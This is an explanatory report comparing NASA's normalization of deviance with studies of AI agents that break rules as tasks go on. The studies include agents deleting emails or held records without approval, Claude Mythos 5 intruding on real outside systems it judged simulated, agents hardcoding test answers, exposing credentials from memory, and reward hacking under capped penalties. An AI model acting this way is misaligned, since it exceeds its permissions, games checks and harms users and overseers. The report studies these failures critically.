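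Shuttle managers handled an anomaly better in 2009. On a flight the previous November, a piece had broken off a valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas to the external tank. It did no harm, but engineers did not know what a larger piece might do to the pipe downstream. Managers could have taken the harmless outcome as reassurance, but after a review that lasted about 13 hours, they put off the next launch. The shuttle flew in March, only after engineers had a way to find valves without cracks.

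The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more safely without changing anything. The valve decision is stronger evidence, because managers stopped for an anomaly that had caused no visible harm.

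Starliner is evidence on the other side. Thrusters had already failed on its uncrewed flight in 2022, and NASA still approved a crew for the next one. In February 2026 the agency released a 311-page report on the crewed flight (Michigan Public, 2026). The investigators found that hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and "cultural breakdowns" had created risks inconsistent with NASA's safety standards for human spaceflight, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*. They also criticized how NASA oversaw Boeing, as Wattles reported in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*. Boeing owned and operated the capsule and NASA was buying a service, so an authority designed for hardware that NASA managed itself had fewer means of oversight.

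As another check after the Columbia accident, Congress required the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which has advised NASA since 1968, to report every year on the agency's safety culture and its compliance with the accident board's recommendations, according to NASA. The panel cannot stop a launch. Its report for 2025 listed technical authority among the agency's main challenges, along with staffing, budgets and the way NASA buys spacecraft.

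In December 2025, the panel also recommended that NASA reconsider how it handles incidents such as Starliner's, according to ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*. In February 2026, twenty months after the thrusters failed, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the cost and because the capsule had lost the ability to manoeuvre near the station.

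## Whether an agent's caution fades during a long task

Researchers can stop an AI agent partway through a task, change one line of its context and run the same model many times from that point. Nobody could run a comparable test on the shuttle program in 1985, removing one burned seal from the record to see whether managers would still have approved the next flight. Several recent studies describe agents that keep a rule early in a task and break it later. Most of these failures have a simpler explanation than normalization of deviance, although they resemble it.

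### A test for an agent

An agent has normalized a violation only if all of the following are true:

1. It had the constraint.
2. It broke the constraint, and no harm appeared.
3. It breaks the constraint again because of that.

It is hard to show that an agent repeated a violation partly because the earlier one did no harm. Repetition alone is weak evidence, since a language model tends to continue whatever pattern its context contains. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models often repeat a command they have just seen fail, so success cannot explain that repetition.

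An agent can also break a rule for reasons unrelated to its earlier violations. The table lists the main explanations and an experiment relevant to each.

| Explanation | What researchers can change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting: the rule no longer affects the agent's actions | Restate the rule just before the decision | Fewer violations |
| Pressure to finish | Remove the pressure, or offer an acceptable way to stop | Fewer violations |
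| Misjudgement of the facts | State the facts plainly | Fewer violations |
| Normalization | Replace an earlier harmless violation with one that drew a complaint | Fewer violations |

An agent can forget a rule, in this sense, while the rule is still in its context. A reminder might also stop an agent that had normalized a violation, so a reminder that works does not prove the agent forgot. To tell the two apart, researchers also have to change the agent's history.

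### Rules that lose their hold

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each model helped debug a web application over up to 25 turns (a turn is one message and its reply). In the second turn, it read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At a chosen turn, the user asked for a long report that tested all eight rules at once.

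One model, Mistral Large 3, followed the ban on bullet points 73 percent of the time at turn 5, 33 percent at turn 16 and 20 percent at turn 25. It still included the incident number every time.

Some models showed little or no decline. Mistral Large 3 obeyed its bans on headers, the first person and the word "however" in at least 87 percent of those trials at every stage. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even at turn 5, so it was not cautious to begin with.

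Gamage proposes that a prohibition loses influence as more text follows it. In a combined analysis, the amount of text predicted failures, but the number of turns did not. Gamage acknowledges that the model might instead be copying its own earlier replies. A reply that includes an incident number gives the model an example to copy, while a reply that leaves out bullet points does not. Once a few bullet points slip in, the model can copy those too.

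Researchers could separate these explanations by testing late turns after an equally long history in which every reply followed the rules. If compliance recovered, the earlier violations caused the decline. Researchers could then test a version in which the user had complained about the bullet points, to learn whether the lack of a complaint mattered or the model was only copying. Forgetting or copying could explain Gamage's results, so the results do not establish normalization. Gamage also writes that restating the rules restores compliance, but reports no test of this.

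Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did test restated rules in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, and they chose rules with more at stake. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. After a long, harmless conversation, the user asks the agent to resume the job but doesn't mention approval, and the agent starts deleting emails.

The researchers built 103 such scenarios and ran each with a short or long history, and with or without a reminder of the rule. The table shows how often an agent completed the task by breaking the rule.

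| Model | Short history, reminder | Short history, no reminder | Long history, reminder | Long history, no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.5's violations rose twelvefold when a long history was combined with a missing reminder, but neither increased violations alone. Llama-3.1-8B, an older and weaker model, often broke the rule after a long history even with a reminder. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the rule was still in the context.

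This is good evidence of forgetting, because the intervening conversation was harmless and the agent started breaking the rule without any earlier violation. Researchers could also test for normalization by inserting an unapproved deletion that nobody objected to into the same long history. If GPT-5.5's violation rate then rose well above 12.4 percent, that would mean the earlier deletion had made violations more likely, though researchers would still have to rule out copying.

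### Pressure to finish

Agents also break rules that they have just written down. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents three tasks that nobody could complete within the rules. In one, the agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit, which it could do only by deleting records under a legal hold. It could always stop and report the problem instead.

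The researchers then told the agent to finish the task and prompted it up to six more times if it tried to stop early. The violation rate across four models rose from 29.2 to 58.3 percent. For the one commercial model among them, it rose from zero to 27.1 percent.

They also used scripted replies to test whether a user could reduce the rule-breaking. Under the added pressure and with no user present, the three open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) broke the rules in 68.8 percent of runs. The rate was little different, at 65.3 percent, when the user said "I trust you" and told the agent to keep going. It fell to 41.7 percent when the user kept asking whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why. That was close to the 38.9 percent seen without the added pressure. Real users may stop asking after a few good answers.

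A larger experiment by the same team shows that forgetting is a poor explanation here. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models in 97 workplace scenarios. Pressure to finish raised violations from 32.2 to 43.6 percent when the rule was in an internal document, but only from 4.7 to 8.5 percent when the user stated the same rule. Of the document-rule violations under pressure, 98.3 percent came after the rule had appeared in the agent's context. In 87 of 98 sampled cases, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. The reason the agent gave most often for going ahead was the user's goal.

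Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0 percent of runs, while gpt-oss-120b broke them in 89.7 percent, so persistence does not necessarily lead to violations.

Both experiments show the effect of pressure to finish, and the second also shows that many models give less weight to a document than to a user. Neither shows normalization, because an agent could count as a violator the first time it broke a rule. Vaughan thought production pressure helped to cause normalization at NASA, but pressure can also cause a violation that has no precedent. To test for normalization, researchers would give an agent two impossible tasks in a row. They would keep the pressure constant and edit the record of the first task to show that the agent had stopped, broken the rule without consequence, or broken it and drawn a complaint.

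### Risk that adds up

A long task is more likely than a short one to include a violation, even if the agent is as careful at the end as at the start. If the chance of a violation is 1 percent at each step, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63 percent. People who see only that long tasks go wrong more often could easily mistake this effect for fading caution.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's *SAFETYDRIFT* (2026) models a related problem, in which steps that look acceptable separately add up to a violation. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to an outsider. Their model tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It uses these to assign one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

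The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 simulated tasks and used most of the runs to estimate how often an agent moved from one level to another. They treated the levels as a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current one. Multiplying the table of these chances by itself gives the forecast for several steps ahead. For example, an agent at the mild level had a 13 percent chance of moving to a violation on the next step. If it stayed at the mild level until it reached a violation, its chance of reaching one within five steps would be 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50 percent. The full model gives 46 percent because some runs move to other levels first.

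The chance of a violation varied widely around the average, depending on the task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85 percent chance of a violation within five steps, but in system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5 percent from every level.

One of the paper's more alarming results, that every agent left unsupervised will eventually commit a violation, follows from how Dhodapkar and Pishori built their model. An agent can never leave the violated level, and every other level has some path to it, so an agent that runs forever must end up there. Their classifier also relies mainly on which tool an agent used and has no access to what the agent sent, so it cannot distinguish an email containing private data from one containing a properly cleaned summary. This may help explain why all 100 research and communication runs counted as violations.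 A statistical test also rejected the model's assumption that only the current level affects the next one, although a version that also used earlier levels detected violations no better.

Dhodapkar and Pishori turned the model into a monitor that caught 94.7 percent of violations in 72 test runs and raised false alarms on 11.8 percent of the safe ones. Simply flagging every communication and data-handling task would have done about as well, catching 180 of 186 violations (97 percent) across all 357 runs, with false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (12 percent). Most of the monitor's accuracy may therefore come from knowing the type of task.

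The model is a useful reminder to judge a sequence of actions as a whole, but its probabilities should not be applied to other agents. It also stops at the first violation, so it cannot show normalization, which concerns what happens afterwards. To check whether caution fades, researchers could compare agents at step 5 and step 20 that had read the same data and had the same tools. If both were equally likely to commit a violation next, the danger would come from the situation rather than from a change in the agent.

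### When an agent misreads its situation

An agent can break a rule more often as a task goes on because it has lost track of the facts, even if it is as cautious as before. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to leave locked files alone while announcements changed which files were locked. Agents that issued commands without reasoning first broke the rule more and more often as the task went on, but only after the first change. Agents that reasoned before acting broke it at a low rate throughout. The agents that didn't reason first had probably lost track of which files were locked, since a relaxed standard would not explain why the rise began with the first change.

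The hardest case to classify comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Whether the models had a constraint is debatable, because none of the instructions said which systems were off limits. But in the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong against a real service, then decided that the service was probably simulated. It kept discounting signs that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the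 systems were real in only 1 percent of its steps.

Anthropic also replayed the incident, pausing at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to its plan, it said they might in up to 88 percent of answers. By step 250 of nearly 1,900, that had fallen to about 15 percent. On its own, this decline looks very much like an agent growing used to a danger.

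Further replays point to several causes. At one decision point, when there were stronger signs that the target was a real system, the share of runs in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model continued about as often as before. Misjudging whether the target was real therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The model dropped its original plan in every run only when it was told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22 percent of runs.

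Pressure to finish clearly mattered in another incident, in which a model's assigned target had shut down. When Anthropic replayed the incident with permission to end an impossible task without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of discovering the shutdown. In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. A notice that access was not permitted reduced how often the model acted against the company from about 69 to 23 percent.

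The best evidence for something like normalization comes from a test in which Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to leave alone any system its task did not name. When the message came last in the context, the model stopped 90 percent of the time. When one turn of the model's own activity followed the message, it stopped 55 percent of the time, and after three turns, 40 percent. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that the model continued partly because it had already been doing so.

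Gamage's explanation would predict a similar decline, since any instruction might have less effect as more text follows it. Anthropic could tell the two explanations apart by filling those three turns with harmless, permitted work of the same length. If the reminder then stayed effective, the model's own conduct had caused the decline. Another replay could vary whether a system's owner had objected to the earlier intrusion. If the model was more likely to intrude again when the owner had not objected, that would be evidence of normalization.

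On the present evidence, Mythos 5 misjudged its situation in a way that favoured finishing the task, and momentum may have contributed. Anthropic relied heavily on other models to classify the answers, and replays that start midway already contain the earlier misconduct, both of which weaken the evidence. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 percent for two newer models.

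### Earlier decisions as precedents

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) have already run most of the experiment that would identify normalization. Their paper, *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, studied 13 open-weight models that approve or refuse requests. In one task, the agent received ten requests to delete files, and the seventh file was under a legal hold. The third was either an ordinary file or one whose legal hold had been lifted, so deleting it was correct in both cases.

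Deleting the file whose hold had been lifted made the agents more likely to delete the one still under a hold. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning got worse by the most, with its share of runs without a violation falling from 94.5 to 47.1 percent. All 13 models did worse, but Qwen3.8-27B's share fell by only 1.1 percentage points, and Seed-OSS-36B's drop of 0.3 points could have been chance.

The researchers then changed the agent's earlier deletion to a refusal and left everything else the same, including the notice that the hold had been lifted. This made the agent more likely to refuse to delete the protected file. Changing the deletion of an ordinary file to a refusal had only about a fifth of the effect. The earlier decision was therefore a cause of the later one, and a general tendency to repeat earlier decisions could not explain most of the effect.

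This resembles NASA's use of approved flights as precedents. When the researchers wrote each file's status next to its name, at least 87 percent of the effect disappeared. Most models they asked had also labelled the forbidden deletion "allowed". But the first deletion broke no rule, so the case fails the second part of the test and is instead a misjudgement caused by a precedent. The researchers could complete the experiment by replacing the correct deletion with a forbidden one, then comparing a version in which it went unnoticed with one in which someone complained.

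*History Anchors* (2026) comes closer to that by starting from bad behaviour. It gave 17 leading models a record of three harmful actions they had not chosen, then let them pick the next step. One version added a sentence asking for consistency with the record. One harmful action was enough to change the choices of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while it took three to change those of GPT-5.5. With the same sentence and a safe record, models chose an unsafe step less than 7 percent of the time. The record clearly mattered, but the request for consistency also put pressure on the models, and the earlier actions were harmful rather than apparently harmless.

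Agents often keep to their goal when their history contains no earlier lapses. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models trading in a simulated stock market mostly kept to their assigned goal, even under deliberate pressure to abandon it. But many of the same models strayed when they took over from a weaker agent that had already strayed. Only GPT-5.1 consistently avoided this.

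## Whether agents learn from getting away with it

NASA's managers knew that earlier flights had returned safely with burned seals, and they used that knowledge to approve the next flight. An AI agent can do something similar if the software around it supplies a record of its earlier actions and their results. Experiments on such agents have had mixed results on whether success makes them less careful, and few involved a real safety rule.

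### How past results reach the next decision

The agent learns from its own results in a loop:

1. It receives a task and the record of what it did before.
2. It chooses an action, such as running a check or skipping it.
3. It receives a result, often with a score.
4. The software adds the action and the result to the record, or asks the model to write a short lesson from them.
5. The next task starts with the longer record.

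The model's parameters don't change. If skipping a check causes no problems, the record fills with successes that took less effort, and the model becomes more likely to skip the check again. A check that catches an error in one of every 500 tasks will have caught nothing in 96 percent of 20-task records, so it will usually look like a waste of time.

### Five easy problems

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran this loop with mathematics problems. An agent earned points for correct answers. It lost 0.7 points if it wrote code to help it and 0.2 if it relied on reasoning alone. The agent solved up to five easy problems, saw its results and had to draw a lesson from them. It then faced one of 157 hard problems, which often required code.

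The table compares agents that went straight to the hard problems with agents that had solved five easy ones first. The researchers had trained two versions of the Qwen3-4B model to use code, one with examples of preferred and rejected answers and the other with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Used code: no easy problems | Used code: after five | Correct: no easy problems | Correct: after five |
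|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, preferred answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The two trained versions started out more accurate than the untrained one but ended up less accurate. Han and colleagues call this an "alignment tipping process", in which experience after release overrides behaviour learned in training.

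The agents were right to skip the code on easy problems but wrong to treat the hard problems as similar, much as shuttle managers assumed that the next flight would be like earlier ones. But no rule required code, and the agents had no anomalies to explain away. The experiment is therefore closer to Starbuck and Milliken's fine-tuning, in which success makes a precaution look unnecessary, than to normalization of deviance.

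It is also unclear whether the agents were making a mistake under their reward scheme. The paper gives the reward for a correct answer to a hard problem as 5 points, but its sample prompt offers 1.2 for a hard problem. At 5 points, the average reward of the version trained by reinforcement learning fell from about 2.5 to 2.0 after costs. At 1.2 points, it rose slightly, from 0.22 to 0.26, so using less code would have improved the agents' results.

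The loss of code also doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. After a single easy problem, the version trained on preferred answers was 9.5 percentage points less accurate on hard problems, although it used code almost as often as before. The longer context may have done some of the harm. Putting unrelated text of the same length before the hard problem would have tested this. Both underlying models were small, so the effect may not be the same size in the leading models of late 2026.

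### When the group gets away with it

In a second experiment by Han and colleagues, eight agents each had $1 million and decided in each of three rounds whether to invest it in a shared pool. If enough agents invested, everyone's money grew by 20 percent. If too few did, the investors lost 20 percent and the others kept what they had. The researchers called investing "collusion" and trained some of the agents against it.

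When success required four investors, this training reduced collusion from 76.8 percent to 57.1 percent with one method and to 35.7 percent with the other. After that, the agents' behavior depended mainly on their own results. When two or four investors were enough, early attempts tended to succeed and more agents invested. In one group, five agents invested in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight investors, early attempts failed, and investing often fell almost to zero by the third round.

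"Collusion" is a misleading name for this behaviour. The instructions did not forbid investing, nobody outside the group lost money, and investing was the sensible choice once enough others were doing it. But the experiment shows that a few results can outweigh a trained preference, and that early failures can stop a practice from spreading. Training had a more lasting effect in another of the paper's games, where agents bargained over a figure such as a noise limit. Over six rounds, the trained agents rarely abandoned their assigned side, while untrained ones did so increasingly often.

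Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, studied actual cheating. They gave teams of three agents coding tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass all five. A scripted fourth teammate then announced that it had written the expected answer into its code and that "everyone does it", said it had left the test failing and reported the problem, or stayed silent.

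Among 1,260 agents built on seven models, 62.9 percent cheated when their teammate was silent, 66.2 percent when it admitted cheating and 55.7 percent when it had been honest. These average changes were small, but the models differed widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78.3 percent of the time with a silent teammate, 98.3 percent with one that admitted cheating and 45.0 percent with an honest one. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did, usually before the teammate had written anything.

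The cheating teammate also affected how agents justified themselves. Of the agents that cheated, 13.7 percent described cheating as normal when the teammate had admitted to it, compared with 3.4 percent when the teammate was silent. One wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites". This is close to Vaughan's idea, because the agents described departing from the instructions as accepted practice. But the teammate's message included the cheating, its success and an excuse for it. A version of the experiment in which the teammate cheated and got into trouble would show how much getting away with it mattered.

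### Lessons from good and bad luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested the narrower question of whether a lucky outcome changes an agent's next decision. He invented 256 routine tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two tools that could do it. A log covered between 180 and 365 earlier runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93 percent of its runs and the worse one in 50 to 70 percent.

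Nakayashiki then scripted one more run, choosing the tool and whether it worked. A model read about this run and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the latest result and the lesson, and picked a tool for the next run. In comparison sessions, an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The whole experiment, including other kinds of note, produced 90,084 answers from 11 models. The table shows how often the models picked the worse tool.

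| Latest run | With the lesson | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

His main measure, called an interaction, is how much more the latest result influenced the agent's choices when the agent also read the lesson. For the better tool, a failure instead of a success raised the share of worse choices by 11.5 percentage points with the lesson. With the irrelevant note, which shows the effect of the result without any lesson, it raised the share by only 0.3 points. The interaction is the difference, 11.2 points or +0.112. For the worse tool, a success instead of a failure raised the share by 0.4 points with the lesson and 0.2 points with the note, an interaction of +0.002.

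Some agents therefore avoided a good tool after an unlucky failure, but agents hardly ever took up a bad tool because of a lucky success. NASA, by contrast, had grown confident in a flawed joint after lucky successes. The agents' behaviour was closer to Denrell and March's hot stove effect.

One possible reason is the wording of the models' instructions for writing lessons. The instructions came from ReasoningBank, a published method for giving agents a memory, and they differ after a success and after a failure. After a failure, the model must explain what went wrong and how to prevent it, even if the decision was sound. Nakayashiki suggests this explanation but did not test it. The log also protected agents from learning too much from a lucky success, because it still showed that the worse tool failed in 30 to 50 percent of runs. Shuttle managers had no such log for launches with damaged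 seals, and their evidence was mostly the safe flights.

Some of the apparently bad choices were defensible. In half of the tasks, the log didn't include a statement that failures were independent one-off events, so an agent could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken. The interaction after an unlucky failure was +0.181 in those tasks, but only +0.042 in the half that included the statement. The models also differed widely. With the lesson from an unlucky failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

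The near-zero result for lucky successes does not rule out the shuttle pattern. NASA relaxed its standard over many flights, whereas these agents read one lesson and made one choice, so they had no established standard to relax. An agent could sensibly ignore one lucky success and still come to rely on the worse tool after twenty. The worse tool also failed often, and after each failure somebody only had to repeat the job by hand. A closer test would offer a shortcut that fails badly once in 100 uses, withhold the log, and let the agent keep choosing and writing lessons.

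One result weakly suggested that lucky successes can mislead agents. After the worse tool succeeded, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it again in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note. This difference passed one of the study's two statistical tests and failed the other.

### Learning about rare losses

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had models choose 100 times between two options and showed them the results of both after each choice. One option always gave 0 points. The other gained 1 point 90 percent of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, an average loss of 0.1 points per choice.

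GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two inexpensive models from 2024, took the gamble in 74 to 90 percent of their choices, depending on the model and how it received its history. People took it 71 percent of the time. The models usually avoided the gamble right after a loss but returned to it by the second round. They relied so heavily on the latest result that an earlier loss barely affected their choices, even when every prompt repeated the full history.

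Later work suggests that not all models have this weakness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, tested five stronger models on a card game. Two of the four decks paid more at first but lost more in the long run because of occasional penalties. All five models learned to avoid those decks, and did so better than the 120 people who played.

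In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) showed 20 models a history of 20 or 100 results for each option and asked for a single choice. Leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stayed fairly close to the option with the best average payoff, while conversational models strayed much further from it. The researchers supplied the history, so the study cannot show whether the models would have become careless while making the choices themselves. Neither study repeated the 100-choice gamble on newer models, so the result of that gamble is best read as a finding about two models from 2024.

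Even perfect arithmetic would not help an agent whose history happened to contain no disaster.

### What happens as memory grows

An agent's violations can increase over time because its work has changed, even if its memory has no effect. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an agent handle real emails from the energy company Enron in the period before its collapse. Violations built up even for an agent without memory, as the emails became more sensitive.

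To separate the two causes, the researchers saved copies of an agent's memory at different lengths and gave each copy the same requests. They counted a violation only if the same model without memory had handled the request safely. Among office assistants in a simulated medical practice and university, the violation rate typically rose as memory grew, reaching 30 to 50 percent in several memory designs. The researchers had picked the requests behind those rates because they caused trouble in a trial run, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. In a typical failure, an agent answered one patient with details from another's file. An agent can mix up files this way without having grown used to a risk.

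A test of coding agents comes closer to normalization. Each agent had earlier saved a note describing a workflow that could expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers surrounded this note with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, harmless developer work. In all seven combinations of model and software, agents exposed the credentials more often as the amount of this work increased. None of the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, warned the user.

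Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute part of the increase to "context normalization", meaning that frequent mention of configurations and credentials made exposing them seem ordinary. They also suggest that safety instructions had less effect as the memory grew. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, because that would require testing an equally long memory about something unrelated. They used only 20 test requests, so a violation rate of 10 percent means violations on two requests.

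In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did control for the length of the added text. Their agents saved experience from harmless tasks, such as using websites, and then received harmful requests. On one web test, GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of the harmful requests before it had any stored experience and 51 percent afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17 to 22 percent. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38 percent and Claude 17 percent, so the content of the memories mattered more than their length. Stored experience made all seven models less safe.

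The memories were examples of completed tasks, and they seem to have made agents more likely to act when they should have refused. But part of the change came from greater competence. In 39 percent of the household cases in which Claude switched from a safe response to an unsafe one, the stored examples had mainly fixed a formatting problem that had kept it from finishing the task.

The agent became even less safe when its memories also included harmful tasks it had carried out. Of these results, this is the most like normalization, because earlier violations led to more of them, though simple copying could also explain it.

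The decline may not always be gradual. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a 2025 paper on agents that learn from experience, describes a customer service simulation in which the agent's safety held steady, then collapsed at round 60. *SEABench* (2026), a newer set of tests, criticizes that work for comparing agents before and after they gained experience without showing that the experience, rather than chance, caused the failures.

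### Safer memories

The simplest protection is to have agents discard older exchanges. The violation rate of office assistants that kept only recent exchanges stayed flat, often at 10 to 20 percent, however long they ran. These assistants also lost any useful information in the older exchanges.

Another option is to check memories after the software retrieves them but before the agent acts. A monitor built by Al-Tawaha and colleagues caught 97 to 98 percent of the violations that memory would have caused in the simulated medical practice and university. Its overall scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false. That might be acceptable if each alarm only made the agent answer without its memory, but having a person review every alarm would take a lot of time.

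Warnings in the prompt are easier to add but seem less effective. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents with misleading memories and biased feedback, found that fixed warnings were not enough. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of stored facts about a user's personality, such as impatience or a taste for risk. In tasks where these traits were irrelevant, the stored facts led agents to choose worse tool settings in 38 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 12 percent with neutral memories. Neither warnings nor filters that removed irrelevant memories fully solved the problem.

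Developers can also change what goes into the memory. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals made agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests. Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons, neither of which worked for every model. Asking the model to judge a decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the rate of worse choices after an unlucky failure from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. Using the same instructions after success and failure, and allowing the model to say that nothing needed to change, reduced the rate to 3.1 percent.

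Both changes discourage agents from reading too much into a single result. That was right in these tasks, where every failure was bad luck. But Nakayashiki did not test failures caused by a real fault. The first burned O-ring was also a single result, and an agent with the same instructions might have decided that nothing needed to change.

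## Whether training could wear down caution

Developers can delete an agent's stored memory, but a careless habit learned in training becomes part of the model's parameters and affects every later task. Reinforcement learning could produce such a habit if shortcuts earn slightly better scores and the harm they cause is too rare to appear during training. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence from real models is mixed.

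### A shortcut that usually pays

Suppose an agent gains 1 point per episode (one complete attempt at a task) by skipping a safety check. Once in 10,000 episodes, skipping the check causes a disaster that subtracts 20,000 points. Disasters therefore subtract an average of 2 points per episode, so the shortcut loses an average of 1 point per episode. An agent with accurate estimates of these odds would always run the check.

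Training adjusts the model after each batch of episodes. If the agent skips the check in all 1,000 episodes of a batch, the chance of no disaster is 0.9999 to the 1,000th power, or about 90 percent. In those batches, skipping the check appears to have no downside. Early in training, when the agent might skip the check in only one episode in ten, about 99 percent of batches would contain no disaster.

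The table shows the average score per use of the shortcut when the agent uses it in every episode.

| | Full penalty | Penalty capped at 10 | No disasters in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch without a disaster | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Batch with one disaster | −19 | +0.99 | Never happens |
| Long-run average | −1 | +0.999 | +1 |

With the full penalty, a long training run should eventually teach the agent to run the check. If the agent kept skipping it, a thousand batches would contain about 100 disasters, and those few large corrections would outweigh the many small rewards. Stopping early is dangerous because about 14 percent of runs would get through their first 20 batches without a disaster.

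With the cap, longer training makes the problem worse, because the shortcut scores higher even in a batch with a disaster. Any cap below 10,000 points has this effect on average. Developers have good reasons to use caps, since one enormous penalty can disrupt everything else the model has learned. When Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program to play Atari games in 2015, they set every gain to +1 and every loss to −1. They acknowledged that this removed the difference between large and small rewards.

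Training environments may also contain no disasters. An agent practising on an isolated test computer cannot destroy real customers' data, so if it deletes a database, it loses at most the points for that exercise.

The result depends on three assumptions: the shortcut scores higher than the careful method, the grader doesn't penalize the shortcut itself, and the agent's score never reflects the full harm. If the grader deducted 2 points whenever the agent skipped the check, training would teach caution even if no disaster occurred.

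Training could make an agent careless, but this would not be normalization of deviance, because no one reinterprets evidence of danger as acceptable. Rasmussen's model is a closer match, since training also favours the small variations in behaviour that take less effort.

Models sometimes write justifications for their shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found an explicit rationale in 72 percent of cheating episodes in one set of tests, a result cited in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Thaman suggests that models often present cheating as legitimate problem-solving. But a written rationale does not show what caused the cheating, and the model may have learned the shortcut simply because it scored well.

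### When every answer gets the same score

A widely used training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works like grading on a curve. The model produces several responses to the same prompt, often eight, and a grader scores them. The method then calculates an "advantage" for each response:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

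Dividing by the standard deviation in effect caps penalties. Suppose four of eight responses skip the safety check and score 1, while the other four run it and score 0. Each skip gets an advantage of +1 and each careful response gets −1. If one of the skips causes the 20,000-point disaster, it gets about −2.65, and the other seven responses, including the three harmless skips, get about +0.38 each. A 2,000-point disaster would produce almost the same numbers. Only about one such group in 2,500 would contain a disaster, so the occasional −2.65 could not offset the +1 that skips get in the other groups.

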